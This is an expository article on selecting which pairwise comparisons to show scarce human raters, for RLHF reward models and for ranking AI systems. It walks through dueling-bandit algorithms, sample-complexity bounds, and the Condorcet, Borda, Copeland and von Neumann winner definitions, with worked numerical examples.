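# Choosing Which Comparisons to Show Human Raters When Feedback Is Scarce

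## How comparisons become a choice or a reward model

Pairwise comparison measures quality by having a person look at two things and name the better one. AI developers use it to rank finished systems and to train language models. For ranking, people choose between two systems' work on the same task. For training, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. In both uses, careful answers cost too much to collect for every pair, so someone has to decide which pairs people see.

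An option is one of the things being compared, such as a response or a whole system. A rater is a person who compares options, and a query is one comparison shown to one rater.

### Why human answers are still scarce

AI systems now supply many of these labels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a human preference label at roughly $1 to more than $10 and that of an AI label at under one cent. Developers still pay people because the two kinds of label tend to have different errors. Lambert describes human data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI data as low in noise and high in bias. Asking more people averages out noise but does not remove bias.

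*Judging the Judges* gives a small example. The study (2026) asked two people and five AI judges about the same 30 pairs, in which one response used markdown formatting (headers, bullets, bold). The people chose the formatted side in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which is hard to tell apart from a coin flip. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Two annotators is very few, but a lean that large is no accident, and asking the same judge again would only repeat it. (Human answers have a version of this problem too: on a misleading pair, raters tend to prefer the worse option.)

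Comparisons that require expertise can take a lot of human time. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had professionals compare AI and human work on tasks drawn from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team collected nine comparisons per task for each model across 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, which at that pace is about a year of full-time work for one person. They also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The team still does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. Although the two rates are close, they don't show whether the grader's errors are random or all lean one way.

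Papers from 2026 describe the same constraint. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, call expert graders the gold standard and list their cost among the main bottlenecks in evaluation. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist, on tasks that can take several hours. One response is the router in *Hybrid Preferences*, which sends some comparisons to people and the rest to a language model. This improves label quality and costs less than having people label everything, but it still requires a way to choose which pairs people see.

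### The preference matrix

Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and a large pool of raters. For each pair there is some probability that a rater drawn from the pool prefers the first option to the second. The table of these probabilities is the preference matrix. Here is an invented one:

| | against A | against B | against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
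| C | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, say that one option beats another when its probability of winning is above one half. The distance from one half is the gap: 0.02 for A against B, 0.10 for A against C. (If raters may declare a tie, each option can take half a point, and the mathematics barely changes.)

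A is the Condorcet winner because it is preferred to each of the other two options with probability above one half. Some preference matrices have no Condorcet winner. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, every option would lose to another, and "the best option" would need a different definition, such as the Borda, Copeland or von Neumann winner.

A learner can't observe the matrix directly, so it estimates the entry for each pair from the share of queries each option has won so far. Ten options make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so querying every pair equally often is rarely sensible.

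### What one close pair costs

Raters disagree with one another, and the same rater may answer differently on different days. This random variation is called rater noise, and repeating a query averages it out. The number of repeats needed depends almost entirely on the gap between the two options being compared.

Take one pair with gap *g*, put it to *n* raters independently, and name the option with more wins. The better option's expected share of wins is 1/2 + *g*. The majority can only point the wrong way if the observed share falls to one half or below, which means missing its expected value by at least *g*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent answers strays from its expectation, limits the probability of that to

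exp(−2*ng*²).

Setting this equal to the error probability *d* that one is willing to accept, and solving for *n*, gives

*n* = ln(1/*d*) / (2*g*²).

With *d* = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 needs about 150 queries and a gap of 0.02 needs about 3,750, so making the gap five times smaller multiplies the number of queries by 25. The bound is cautious (a normal approximation gives about 65 and 1,700), but the number of queries still grows with the inverse square of the gap, and no better statistical method will change that.

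In the example, it takes 150 queries to find out that A beats C and 3,750 to find out that A beats B, which it does only 52% of the time. At the pace of the GDPval graders, 3,750 queries would take close to two years of full-time expert work.

Most pairs are probably easier than this. Two raters who answer independently agree with probability 1/2 + 2*g*², so an agreement rate of 71% corresponds to a gap *g* of about 0.32, if we ignore ties and assume that all pairs are equally hard. A pair with that gap takes about 15 queries. But the options competing for first place tend to be similar in quality, so close pairs tend to occur where the ranking matters most.

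The formula also assumes that we know the gap beforehand. In practice, a learner can keep a confidence interval around the observed share of wins and stop once the interval excludes one half. Yue, Broder and colleagues prove in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* that this still takes on the order of 1/*g*² queries, times a logarithmic factor that accounts for checking repeatedly and running many such contests at once.

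An algorithm needs fewer comparisons if it may return any option within a set tolerance of the best. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe algorithms of this kind. If A is the best option and B is within a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm can return either one without determining which is better.

### Dueling bandits and three ways to keep accounts

The theory of choosing such queries grew out of web search. A search company wants to know which of two ranking methods serves its users better. Paying people to judge the relevance of results is expensive, and their judgments don't reflect who is searching or why. Clicks are free, but users tend to click on results near the top, relevant or not. Earlier work had addressed this by mixing the results of two ranking methods into one list and checking which method's results got more clicks. This reliably shows which method is better, though it doesn't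 reliably measure how good either one is.

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, turned this into a general problem. The name adapts the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler must decide which slot machine arms to pull without knowing their payouts. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms at a time and sees only which one won.

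Their algorithm makes a small random change to its current ranking method and compares the two versions. If the changed version wins, the algorithm moves the current method a step toward it. They proved an upper bound on the average loss per comparison that shrinks in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving that bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, which is feasible for a search engine with a steady stream of clicks but not for a panel of oncologists.

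The loss here is regret, which measures how far the options shown during learning fall short of the best one. Busa-Fekete and colleagues define it for one query as the average of the two shown options' shortfalls. In the example, showing A and B gives a regret of (0 + 0.02)/2 = 0.01, and showing A and C gives 0.05. Regret is a natural measure when the raters are also the customers. Yue and colleagues give the case of a search engine newly installed on a company's intranet, which has to pick among several built-in ranking methods while employees are already using it.

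An hour of a paid rater's time costs the same whether the options compared are good or bad, so the relevant measure is sample complexity rather than regret. Sample complexity is the number of queries needed to reach a stated goal with a stated probability of error. The two measures can weigh the same comparisons differently. Settling A against B takes 25 times as many queries as settling A against C, but only five times as much regret (37.5 against 7.5), because each A–B query adds so little regret. An algorithm built for low regret will also end up comparing its top-ranked option with itself forever. This is harmless in a search engine, but it makes no sense to pay a rater for those comparisons.

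When we count queries, we can still set up the problem in two ways. Under fixed confidence, the learner gets a target error probability, such as 5%, and tries to meet it with as few queries as possible. Under a fixed budget, it gets a set number of queries and tries to make its final answer as reliable as possible. Most theory assumes fixed confidence, but most organisations have a fixed budget, so applying the theorems in practice takes some care. For example, with a budget of 500 queries for a single pair, the result for A against C is almost certainly right, but the result for A against B is still wrong nearly one time in five.

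### From answers to scores

So far every pair has needed its own queries. A reward model can't work like that, because it has to score responses that no rater has ever seen. It needs an assumption that connects one comparison to another, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each option has a hidden score *s*, and the probability of a preference depends only on the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))).

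Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The model fits the matrix above to two decimal places with scores of 0.41 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model also rules out cycles, because scores on a single line always have an order.

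Liu and colleagues discuss an example from PRISM, a collection of human judgments on chatbot answers. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's answer is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a suggestion to check a recent source, and the rater prefers this second answer. To learn from many such choices, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.

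In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, and training becomes a logistic regression on the *difference* in features between the two responses. Comparing two responses with identical features therefore gives the model no information, whatever the rater says. For a given difference in features, one answer helps most when the true preference is near 50–50, because the information it carries is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.09 at *p* = 0.9. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier lesson, because a single rating of a close pair can be useful for training even though it is very hard to determine which response is better.

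A reward model can put a pair near 50–50 for different reasons. Raters may be evenly split, and this rater noise will remain even after a thousand more answers. Or the model may not have been trained on similar responses. Uncertainty that more data would remove is called model uncertainty, and developers often estimate it by training several copies of the reward model and measuring how much they disagree. Active selection, which chooses each query based on earlier answers and the current model, depends heavily on distinguishing rater noise from model uncertainty.

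### What the queries are for

Which pairs are worth asking about depends on the goal, and people who disagree about selection methods often have different goals in mind.

Picking the best option from a fixed list requires very little information about most of the others. Once option C has clearly lost to option A, further queries about C are wasted, and the remaining queries should go to the options that could still win. Public leaderboards need somewhat more information because they rank the whole list. *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI models on data analysis, fits Bradley-Terry scores to people's votes and separately to the votes of three AI judges on the same 500 pairs, then checks whether the rankings match. Both tasks involve estimating only a few numbers, and every option comes up repeatedly.

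A reward model has to score responses outside its training data accurately. Training a language model against it also pushes that model toward whatever responses score well, including those that score well by mistake, so developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. For training a reward model, asking raters about a thousand different pairs once each may be far more useful than asking about one pair a thousand times, even though one answer per pair doesn't settle which response raters prefer.

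Sending people the cases where the model is least confident is a good way to find errors only if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok, a task that involves labelling single items rather than comparing pairs. For three of the four underlying language models, training on 25,000 AI labels, which cost $29, beat training on the full human set, which cost $316. But with human labels, 2–14% of a classifier's errors were made with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11–30% with labels from one AI annotator and 21–39% with labels from the other. A reviewer who sees only low-confidence cases will miss all of these errors, so an audit also has to include some cases where the model is highly confident.

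## Searching for the option that beats every other

A developer who has to pick one option from a fixed list can look for the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority of raters prefer to each of the others. When one exists, it is easy to defend, because most raters would vote against replacing it with any other option on the list.

The choice also doesn't depend on which losing options are on the list. If we take option C out of the earlier example, A still beats B. An average win rate is less stable, because adding a few weak options that B beats more often than A does can lift B's average above A's. The losing options also don't need a consistent order and may beat one another in a cycle. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, call the existence of a Condorcet winner the weakest of the structural assumptions they compare.

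*K* options form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, or 378 for 28 options. Proving that one of the 28 is the winner only requires comparing it with the other 27, so a learner that finds a likely winner early can skip most of the remaining pairs.

### Knocking options out

In the earlier matrix, A narrowly beats B, and both beat C more clearly. Interleaved Filter, an early algorithm from Yue and colleagues, can find A as follows, according to *Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022).

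1. Choose a candidate, say B.
2. Compare B with each remaining option in turn, one query at a time, and keep a confidence interval for each pair.
3. When an interval excludes one half, remove the loser. B's gap over C is 0.08, so C drops out after about 230 queries.
4. Keep comparing B with A. After about 3,750 queries the interval excludes one half in A's favour, so B drops out and A becomes the candidate.
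5. Compare A with whatever remains. Nothing does, so A is the answer.

The total is about 4,000 queries, using the cautious formula with a 5% error per pair and ignoring the extra queries needed for repeated checking. Giving all three pairs the 3,750 queries that the closest one needs would take 11,250. It was safe not to compare A and C, because an option that loses to any other option can't be the Condorcet winner.

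Each settled contest removes one option, so the algorithm settles *K* − 1 contests, or 27 for 28 options. (Some queries also go to contests that it never finishes.)

Nearly all the queries in the example compare A with B. This is unavoidable because B loses only to A, but close contests at the top can sometimes be avoided. Suppose A beats B by a gap of 0.3, B beats C by 0.3, and A beats C by only 0.001. About 17 queries show that B loses to A, and 17 more show that C loses to B, so A must be the Condorcet winner if one exists. Settling A against C directly would take about 1.5 million queries. Interleaved Filter may still need those queries, because it permanently drops B if B loses to A before C has lost to B, and A must then beat C directly.

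### What the search costs

Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how much such shortcuts can save. They start from an older bound by Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*. Up to logarithmic factors, it puts the number of queries at

*old sum* = ln(1/*d*) × Σ 1/*g*(*i*)².

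Here *d* is the accepted error probability, *g*(*i*) is the gap by which the winner beats option *i*, and the sum runs over the other *K* − 1 options. The sum depends only on the winner's duels, so one close rival can dominate it.

The newer bound also lets the learner rule out an option by showing that it loses to anyone. Rank option *i*'s losses from heaviest to lightest, and write *L*(*i*, *s*) for the gap in the *s*-th heaviest. The learner has to find an opponent that beats option *i* by at least that much, and then certify the loss. Certifying one loss for every option costs

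*certifying* = ln(1/*d*) × Σ 1/*L*(*i*, *s*)².

As for finding the opponents, if *s* of the *K* options beat option *i* by at least *L*(*i*, *s*), an opponent picked at random is one of them with probability of about *s*/*K*. The learner therefore has to try around *K*/*s* opponents, at around 1/*L*² queries each. Over all the losing options this comes to

*finding* = Σ *K*/(*s* *L*(*i*, *s*)²) + ln(1/*d*) × max *K*/(*s* *L*(*i*, *s*)²).

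The second term is the number of comparisons used in the longest search. It is the only part of the total needed to find the winning option that grows as the required confidence rises.

The value of *s* can differ from option to option. A small *s* corresponds to a heavy loss, which takes few queries to certify but may be hard to find. Saad and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *d*, their algorithm needs no more queries than the smaller of two quantities, up to constants and logarithmic factors: the old sum, and the lowest total number of queries achievable for finding and certifying losses. The algorithm doesn't need to know the best values of *s* beforehand.

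In an example with 100 options, the winner beats 98 of the others by 0.3 and one rival by 0.001. Every losing option, including the rival, loses to at least 12 others by 0.3. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two accounts compare as follows.

| | Calculation | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old sum | 98/0.3² + 1/0.001² | about 1,001,000 |
| Certifying | 99/0.3² | 1,100 |
| Finding | 99 × 100/(12 × 0.3²), plus one more search | about 9,300 |
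| New total | | about 10,400 |

The rival accounts for almost all of the old sum. It adds no more to the new total than any other option, because the learner can show that it loses badly to a different option and never has to determine whether it loses to the winner. About nine tenths of the new total goes to finding strong opponents. If the learner already had a list of them, 1,100 queries would be enough.

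These figures illustrate scaling and are not forecasts. The guarantee omits logarithmic factors, one of them raised to the sixth power, and these could cancel out a hundredfold saving in a problem of this size.

The shortcut also relies more heavily on the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose the rival actually beat the supposed winner by 0.001. Ruling out the other 99 options would still select the same option, without revealing that it loses to the rival. A learner that checked all of that option's duels would eventually discover the loss.

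### How the newer algorithm works

The algorithm of Saad and colleagues starts with a tentative budget and eliminates options in rounds. In each round, it divides its queries among the surviving options and splits each option's share into three parts.

The algorithm uses a quarter of the comparisons to look for a strong opponent. It searches all *K* options, including those it has already eliminated, which avoids a problem that Interleaved Filter can have. It uses another quarter to measure the gap against the opponent it found. It uses the remaining half to measure more roughly how the option does against the other survivors, by estimating a gap that lies between the worst eighth and the worst quarter of the option's results.

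This rougher measure protects a winner that has one close rival. The winner's duel with that rival may look like a tie, or even a loss, but the winner still beats most of the field comfortably. Many weaker options lose to at least a quarter of the survivors, which lowers their scores. The algorithm adds the two measures (counting the strong-opponent result only if it is a loss), ranks the survivors by the total and removes the bottom eighth. With 100 options, it takes 23 rounds to get down to one.

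The algorithm then stops if the scores at the cut-off were clearly negative in every round, which means that it removed only options that lose to another option, or if a direct test shows that the survivor beats every other option. Otherwise, it doubles the budget and starts again.

Saad and colleagues compared it with two older methods on simulated matrices. With 64 options, it needed fewer queries than the method of Maiti and colleagues. A 2016 method by Zohar Karnin, which finds a strong opponent for each option and then verifies those pairs, was competitive at that size but fell far behind as the number of options rose from 100 to 900. The team built these matrices to contain useful duels between losing options, and rescaled each method to offset the very conservative constants in the theory. The results therefore support the predicted growth in the number of queries with *K* more than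 any particular count.

### Why the cost can't fall much further

Any algorithm that errs with probability at most *d* needs, on average, at least

¼ × ln(1/(4*d*)) × Σ 1/*L*(*i*, 1)²

queries, where *L*(*i*, 1) is option *i*'s heaviest loss. This is roughly the cost of certification for a learner that already knows every option's strongest opponent.

A second lower bound covers the search. Saad and colleagues take a preference matrix and construct another with the same winner and the same key gaps, but with the strong opponents in different places. On the new matrix, any such algorithm has a probability of at least *d* of needing the full number of comparisons for certifying plus finding, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The proof treats each losing option as a row of numbers with a few negative entries, which no method can locate without sampling the row.

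The second bound concerns bad runs. The average number of comparisons can be much lower, by up to a factor of *K* when *d* is tiny, but someone with a fixed budget has to plan for the bad runs. Both bounds assume gaps of at most 0.25, a technical condition that the 100-option example slightly breaks by using 0.3. With 0.25 instead, its total rises to about 15,000.

### When there is no shortcut

Strong stochastic transitivity is the assumption that if one option beats a second, and the second beats a third, then the first beats the third by at least the larger of the two gaps. The A, B, C matrix satisfies it because A beats B by 0.02, B beats C by 0.08, and A beats C by 0.10. Any matrix that follows the Bradley-Terry model also satisfies it.

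Under this assumption, every losing option loses by its widest margin to the winner. *L*(*i*, 1) then equals *g*(*i*), the lower bound matches the old sum, and duels between losing options can't reduce the number of comparisons by more than constant and logarithmic factors. A developer who believes that quality lies on a single scale should expect a close contest to require the full number of comparisons.

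If the options can be ranked, part of the saving is unavailable, even without any assumption about the size of the gaps. The second-best option loses only to the best one, so if those two are close, the learner has to compare them directly until it can tell which is better. It can avoid a close comparison only when the rival loses clearly to some third option. In the 100-option example, every losing option loses to at least 11 other losing options, which is possible only if some of them form cycles.

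It is unclear how often real preferences offer such a shortcut. Gharat and colleagues examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models, and found that strong stochastic transitivity failed in all four of their datasets. But these failures may not provide the shortcut. In their text-to-image data, the winner is the strongest opponent of each of the seven other models, so the old sum is about as low as the number of queries can go. That number is modest because the winner's smallest gap is 0.10. By the formula for a single pair, its seven duels would take about 520 queries in total, at a 5% error each.

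### An early test on human judgments

Mohankumar and Khapra tested 13 dueling-bandit algorithms on 13 sets of human judgments about generated text. The sets covered translation, grammar correction, paraphrasing, summarisation and turning data into sentences, with 7 to 28 systems in each. At each step, the algorithm chose two systems and received a human judgment comparing their outputs for a randomly chosen input. The baseline, uniform sampling, was equally likely to choose any pair.

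They ran each algorithm 200 times and recorded the number of queries after which at least 190 of the runs named the right system. The best algorithm overall was RMED. It keeps an estimate of how likely each system is to be the Condorcet winner, uses that to choose one system, and pairs it with the system most likely to beat it. RMED needed 80% fewer queries than uniform sampling, averaged over the 13 datasets. These are some of the results:

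| Dataset | Systems | Uniform | RMED | Knockout | Beat the Mean | Interleaved Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E2E (data to text) | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 | 7,708 | 2,541 | 718,492 |
| ParaBank (paraphrases) | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 17,418 | 10,175 | 605,825 |
| CoNLL-2014 (grammar) | 13 | 61,369 | 9,364 | 8,055 | over 1,000,000 | 713,522 |
| WMT16 Turkish–English | 9 | 19,479 | 2,028 | 3,415 | 32,010 | 117,762 |
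| WMT15 Finnish–English | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 | 5,104 | 2,926 | 101,380 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 11 | 5,893 | 1,162 | 4,953 | 2,038 | 70,071 |

RMED's reduction in the number of comparisons ranges from 40% on the Finnish data to 97% on ParaBank. The number of systems explains part of this difference. When Mohankumar and Khapra took subsets of the ParaBank systems, the number of comparisons needed grew with the square of the number of systems under uniform sampling and roughly linearly under RMED.

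Choosing pairs adaptively does not always reduce the number of queries, however. Interleaved Filter did worse than uniform sampling on 12 of the 13 datasets, and on E2E it needed 11 times as many queries. This is probably because it changes its candidate only after a confidence interval has excluded one half, whereas RMED can favour the current leader at any time. Beat the Mean, which removes systems with poor average results, needed the fewest queries of any method on E2E and ParaBank but more than a million on three other datasets.

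Only RMED, RUCB and RCS beat uniform sampling on every dataset. They are also the only three of the 13 algorithms whose guarantees assume only that a Condorcet winner exists. Most of the rest assume some order among all the systems, and the others look for the more general Copeland winner. With 13 datasets this could be a coincidence, but it fits the theory. An algorithm that relies on an order can go wrong when no such order exists, and one that allows for having no Condorcet winner uses queries on that possibility.

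The 80% figure needs some qualification. Mohankumar and Khapra counted queries in hindsight, knowing the right answer, and the algorithms had no rule for deciding when to stop. A real user would need more queries to be sure. The raters were also simulated, in a sense. The E2E dataset contains only 17,089 human comparisons, so an experiment with 65,739 queries must have reused many of them. Many of the comparisons also came from translation raters who had ranked five outputs at a time, and Mohankumar and Khapra split each ranking into pairs.

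Raters can work in parallel with little loss of efficiency, even though an adaptive algorithm uses each answer to choose later queries. When Mohankumar and Khapra delayed the answers to mimic this, the leading algorithms needed about as many queries as they did without the delay.

Mohankumar and Khapra then let automatic metrics answer some of the queries, and asked people only when a metric's prediction was uncertain. The best version, with a metric trained on similar human judgments, cut the human queries by a further 89% on average. On E2E they fell from 3,753 to 40. Forty answers are very few for 16 systems, so the choice must depend mostly on the metric, and any consistent bias in it would carry over to the result. All ten off-the-shelf metrics did worse than chance on the summaries, so the researchers left that dataset out of this part. They advise checking a metric against a small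 set of human labels first and dropping it if it does little better than chance.

### Recent work on prices and stopping

Gharat and colleagues also account for the price of each query. Generating a response with a large model can cost far more than with a small one, so the least expensive way to rule out an option may be to compare it with a cheaper opponent that beats it by a smaller margin. When the gap *g* is small, ruling out an option through a given opponent costs about the price of one query on that pair divided by 2*g*², times a factor that depends on the confidence required. Their lower bound adds up the lowest such cost for each losing option.

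In one three-option example, the first option beats the second 63% of the time and the third 65% of the time, and the second beats the third 60% of the time. If all three cost the same to run, the first should be compared with both of the others to confirm that it is the best. If the first costs four times as much to run as each of the others, it is cheaper to rule out the third by showing that it loses to the second.

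Their algorithm estimates the preference matrix as it goes and steers its queries towards the cheapest set of duels. On the four Chatbot Arena datasets, a round-robin baseline and a version of Karnin's method cost from 3.4 to more than 10 times as much. Very little of this saving came from taking prices into account, since the same algorithm cost only 2% to 6% more when it ignored them. A variant with a simpler stopping rule, based on ordinary confidence intervals, was cheaper than the main algorithm on all four datasets, but only the main algorithm has a proof of optimality.

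The tests used short lists, such as five text models and eight image models, and an error probability of one in ten billion. Under those conditions, certification accounts for most of the cost and finding strong opponents for relatively little. The prices also covered only the models, not the raters. If a comparison takes an expert an hour, the difference in price between two models hardly matters, though the method would work just as well with differences in reading time.

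*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) produces a full ranking with a standard sorting algorithm, such as merge sort. Each time two models need to be compared, the method collects human votes until one is clearly ahead. Merge sort needs at most 213 of these contests to order 46 models, out of 1,035 possible pairs. If there is a Condorcet winner and every contest is decided correctly, that model ranks first even when the models below it form cycles.

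The test for a single pair works like a series of bets. Each model starts with a stake of 1, which grows when a rater prefers that model and shrinks when a rater prefers the other. The test ends when either stake reaches 20. The weaker model's stake has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high, so checking the stakes often or stopping the test at any point doesn't invalidate the result.

On three sets of recorded preferences, the quicksort version used 7% to 22% of the available comparisons. Its rankings agreed with 61.0%, 59.3% and 74.7% of the preferences, compared with 62.6%, 59.8% and 75.0% for a Bradley-Terry ranking fitted to all the data. Active Ranking, an older adaptive method, used 52% to 73% of the comparisons and produced the worst ranking of any method on all three sets.

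Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tried choosing which prompts to use when comparing two models. When they picked prompts where the predicted preference was closest to even, they needed fewer votes than with random prompts in only 12% to 38% of trials. An evenly split vote gives little evidence about which model is better overall. Picking prompts that a language model predicted would produce a clear preference worked better, but it beat random prompts in only 57% to 59% of trials.

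Tolerating more errors on close pairs saved even more comparisons. Close pairs take the most comparisons to settle, and misordering them does the least damage to the ranking. This approach used 27% to 41% fewer comparisons than quicksort with a fixed error rate for every pair, and agreement with raters' preferences changed by less than one percentage point.

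## Winners that always exist

The algorithms described so far look for an option that beats every other, but some preference matrices have no such option. Borda, Copeland and von Neumann winners exist for every matrix, but they can differ from one another, and finding each kind takes a different number of queries.

### One cycle, three answers

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.9, and C beats A with probability 0.6. These preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

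| | against A | against B | against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

An option's Borda score is its average probability of beating the other options:

Borda(*i*) = Σ *p*(*i*, *j*) / (*K* − 1).

Here *p*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that a rater prefers option *i* to option *j*, and the sum runs over the other *K* − 1 options. A scores (0.55 + 0.40)/2 = 0.475, B scores 0.675 and C scores 0.35, so B is the Borda winner.

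The Copeland score counts victories and ignores their size:

Copeland(*i*) = the number of options *j* with *p*(*i*, *j*) > 1/2.

Each option beats exactly one other, so all three tie, and the developer needs some further rule to choose among them.

A von Neumann winner is a lottery that draws option *i* with probability *w*(*i*). The weights must make the lottery win at least half the time against any fixed opponent *j*:

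Σ *w*(*i*) *p*(*i*, *j*) ≥ 1/2 for every option *j*.

In a cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the gap between the other two. The gaps are 0.40 for B–C, 0.10 for C–A and 0.05 for A–B, so A gets about 73%, B 18% and C 9%. Against A, this lottery wins 0.73 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 0.45 + 0.09 × 0.60 = 0.50 of the time, and it breaks even against B and C too. A gets most of the weight even though it loses to C, because B beats C so heavily that a small chance of drawing B offsets C's advantage over A.

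*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed this kind of winner and showed that one always exists. Suppose two players each name an option and a rater picks between them. This game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a randomised strategy that at least breaks even against any opponent. Voting theorists had studied such strategies since 1965 as "maximal lotteries", as *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes.

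### The case for each rule

The rules can disagree even when a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. A is the Condorcet winner, so it has the highest Copeland score and the von Neumann lottery picks it with probability 1. But A's Borda score is 0.55 and B's is 0.70, so the Borda rule picks B, although 55% of raters prefer A to B.

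Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, defend this kind of result with an example. One option beats every other with probability 0.51. A second option loses to the first with probability 0.51 but always beats the rest. They argue that if these were T-shirt designs, the second should obviously win. They add that the Borda winner is more robust to errors in the estimated probabilities, since a Condorcet winner with several win probabilities close to one half can easily appear to lose.

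How convincing this is depends on the losing options. In the A, B, C matrix, B overtakes A only because it does so well against C, which is a poor reason to choose B if nobody would deploy C.

In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) count victories because this is a simple extension of the Condorcet idea. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only Copeland winner. They had search companies in mind, for which each comparison of two ranking methods is a costly live experiment and an algorithm that may never reach a decision is unacceptable.

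Dudík and colleagues object that a Copeland winner can still lose to another option, whereas their lottery, the von Neumann winner, never loses to any option on average. In their example matrix of five options, the fourth is both the Copeland and the Borda winner. It beats three of the others but loses to the first option 75% of the time. The von Neumann winner picks the first three options equally often and never picks the fourth, which it beats about 52% of the time.

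Such conflicts were rare in their data. They sampled more than a million preference matrices from a Microsoft web-search dataset, and in over 99.9% of them the lottery included at least one Copeland winner. No lottery used more than five options, and the vast majority used one or three.

### How many queries each rule needs

A learner can estimate a Borda score without measuring every pair. To test an option, it draws an opponent at random and records whether the option wins. The expected result is the Borda score, so the problem becomes an ordinary bandit in which each option has its own average reward.

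Telling apart two scores that differ by *s* takes about ln(1/*d*)/*s*² queries for each option, where *d* is the accepted probability of error. In the cycle, B's score is 0.2 higher than A's and 0.325 higher than C's. With *d* = 0.05, that means about 75 queries each for A and B and 28 for C, or fewer than 180 in total. The Copeland rule depends on which option wins each pair, so by the single-pair formula it needs about 600, 150 and 10 queries for the three pairs, and the result is still a tie.

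Jamieson and colleagues show that the number of queries needed to find the Borda winner grows with the sum of 1/*s*² over the losing options, up to logarithmic factors, where *s* is the difference between an option's score and the winner's. If these differences stay the same size as the list grows, the number of queries grows linearly with *K*, the number of options. They contrasted this with Condorcet search, where the best bounds at the time grew at least as fast as *K*², but newer bounds have removed that contrast.

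Averaging can also make a clear difference hard to see. Suppose two of 100 options perform identically except against one opponent, where their chances of winning differ by 0.2. Their Borda scores differ by 0.2/99, and telling them apart with random opponents takes about 730,000 queries each. If the learner knew which opponent to use, 75 each would be enough.

Jamieson and colleagues found that, in two web-search datasets, comparisons with a few well-chosen opponents were enough to show that the best option had a higher score than its rivals. Their algorithm looks for such opponents as it runs. But they also proved that, for matrices with entries between 3/8 and 5/8, no algorithm can improve much on the general sum unless the matrix has some structure of this kind.

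For Copeland winners, Zoghi and colleagues offer two algorithms, both of which assume that no pair is exactly tied. Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every entry in the matrix. It chooses an option that could still be the winner on the optimistic estimates, and compares it with an opponent likely to rule it out. After *T* queries, its expected regret is at most on the order of

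(*K*² + (*C* + *L*) *K* ln *T*) / Δ²,

where *C* is the number of Copeland winners, *L* is the number of options that beat each of them, and Δ is the smallest of the gaps that matter for identifying them. The *K*² term dominates for long lists. Zoghi and colleagues mention that Bing ran 200 experiments at once on any given day. With 200 options, *K* ln *T* doesn't overtake *K*² until *T* passes *e*²⁰⁰.

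Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB) avoids that term. It picks an option and a random opponent, repeats the query until one of them is clearly ahead, and gives the option a point if it won. The bound on its regret is on the order of

*K* (*L* + log *K*) log *T* / *g*²,

where *g* is the smallest gap in the whole matrix. The disadvantage is that SCB may spend many queries on a close contest between two weak options, which CCB can recognise as irrelevant.

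These bounds are loose. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2016) derives the lowest long-run regret that any reliable algorithm can achieve. On sets of 16 ranking methods from the Microsoft data, CCB's bound was over 1,000 times higher than this minimum, while the bound for the paper's own practical algorithm was within about 10% of it.

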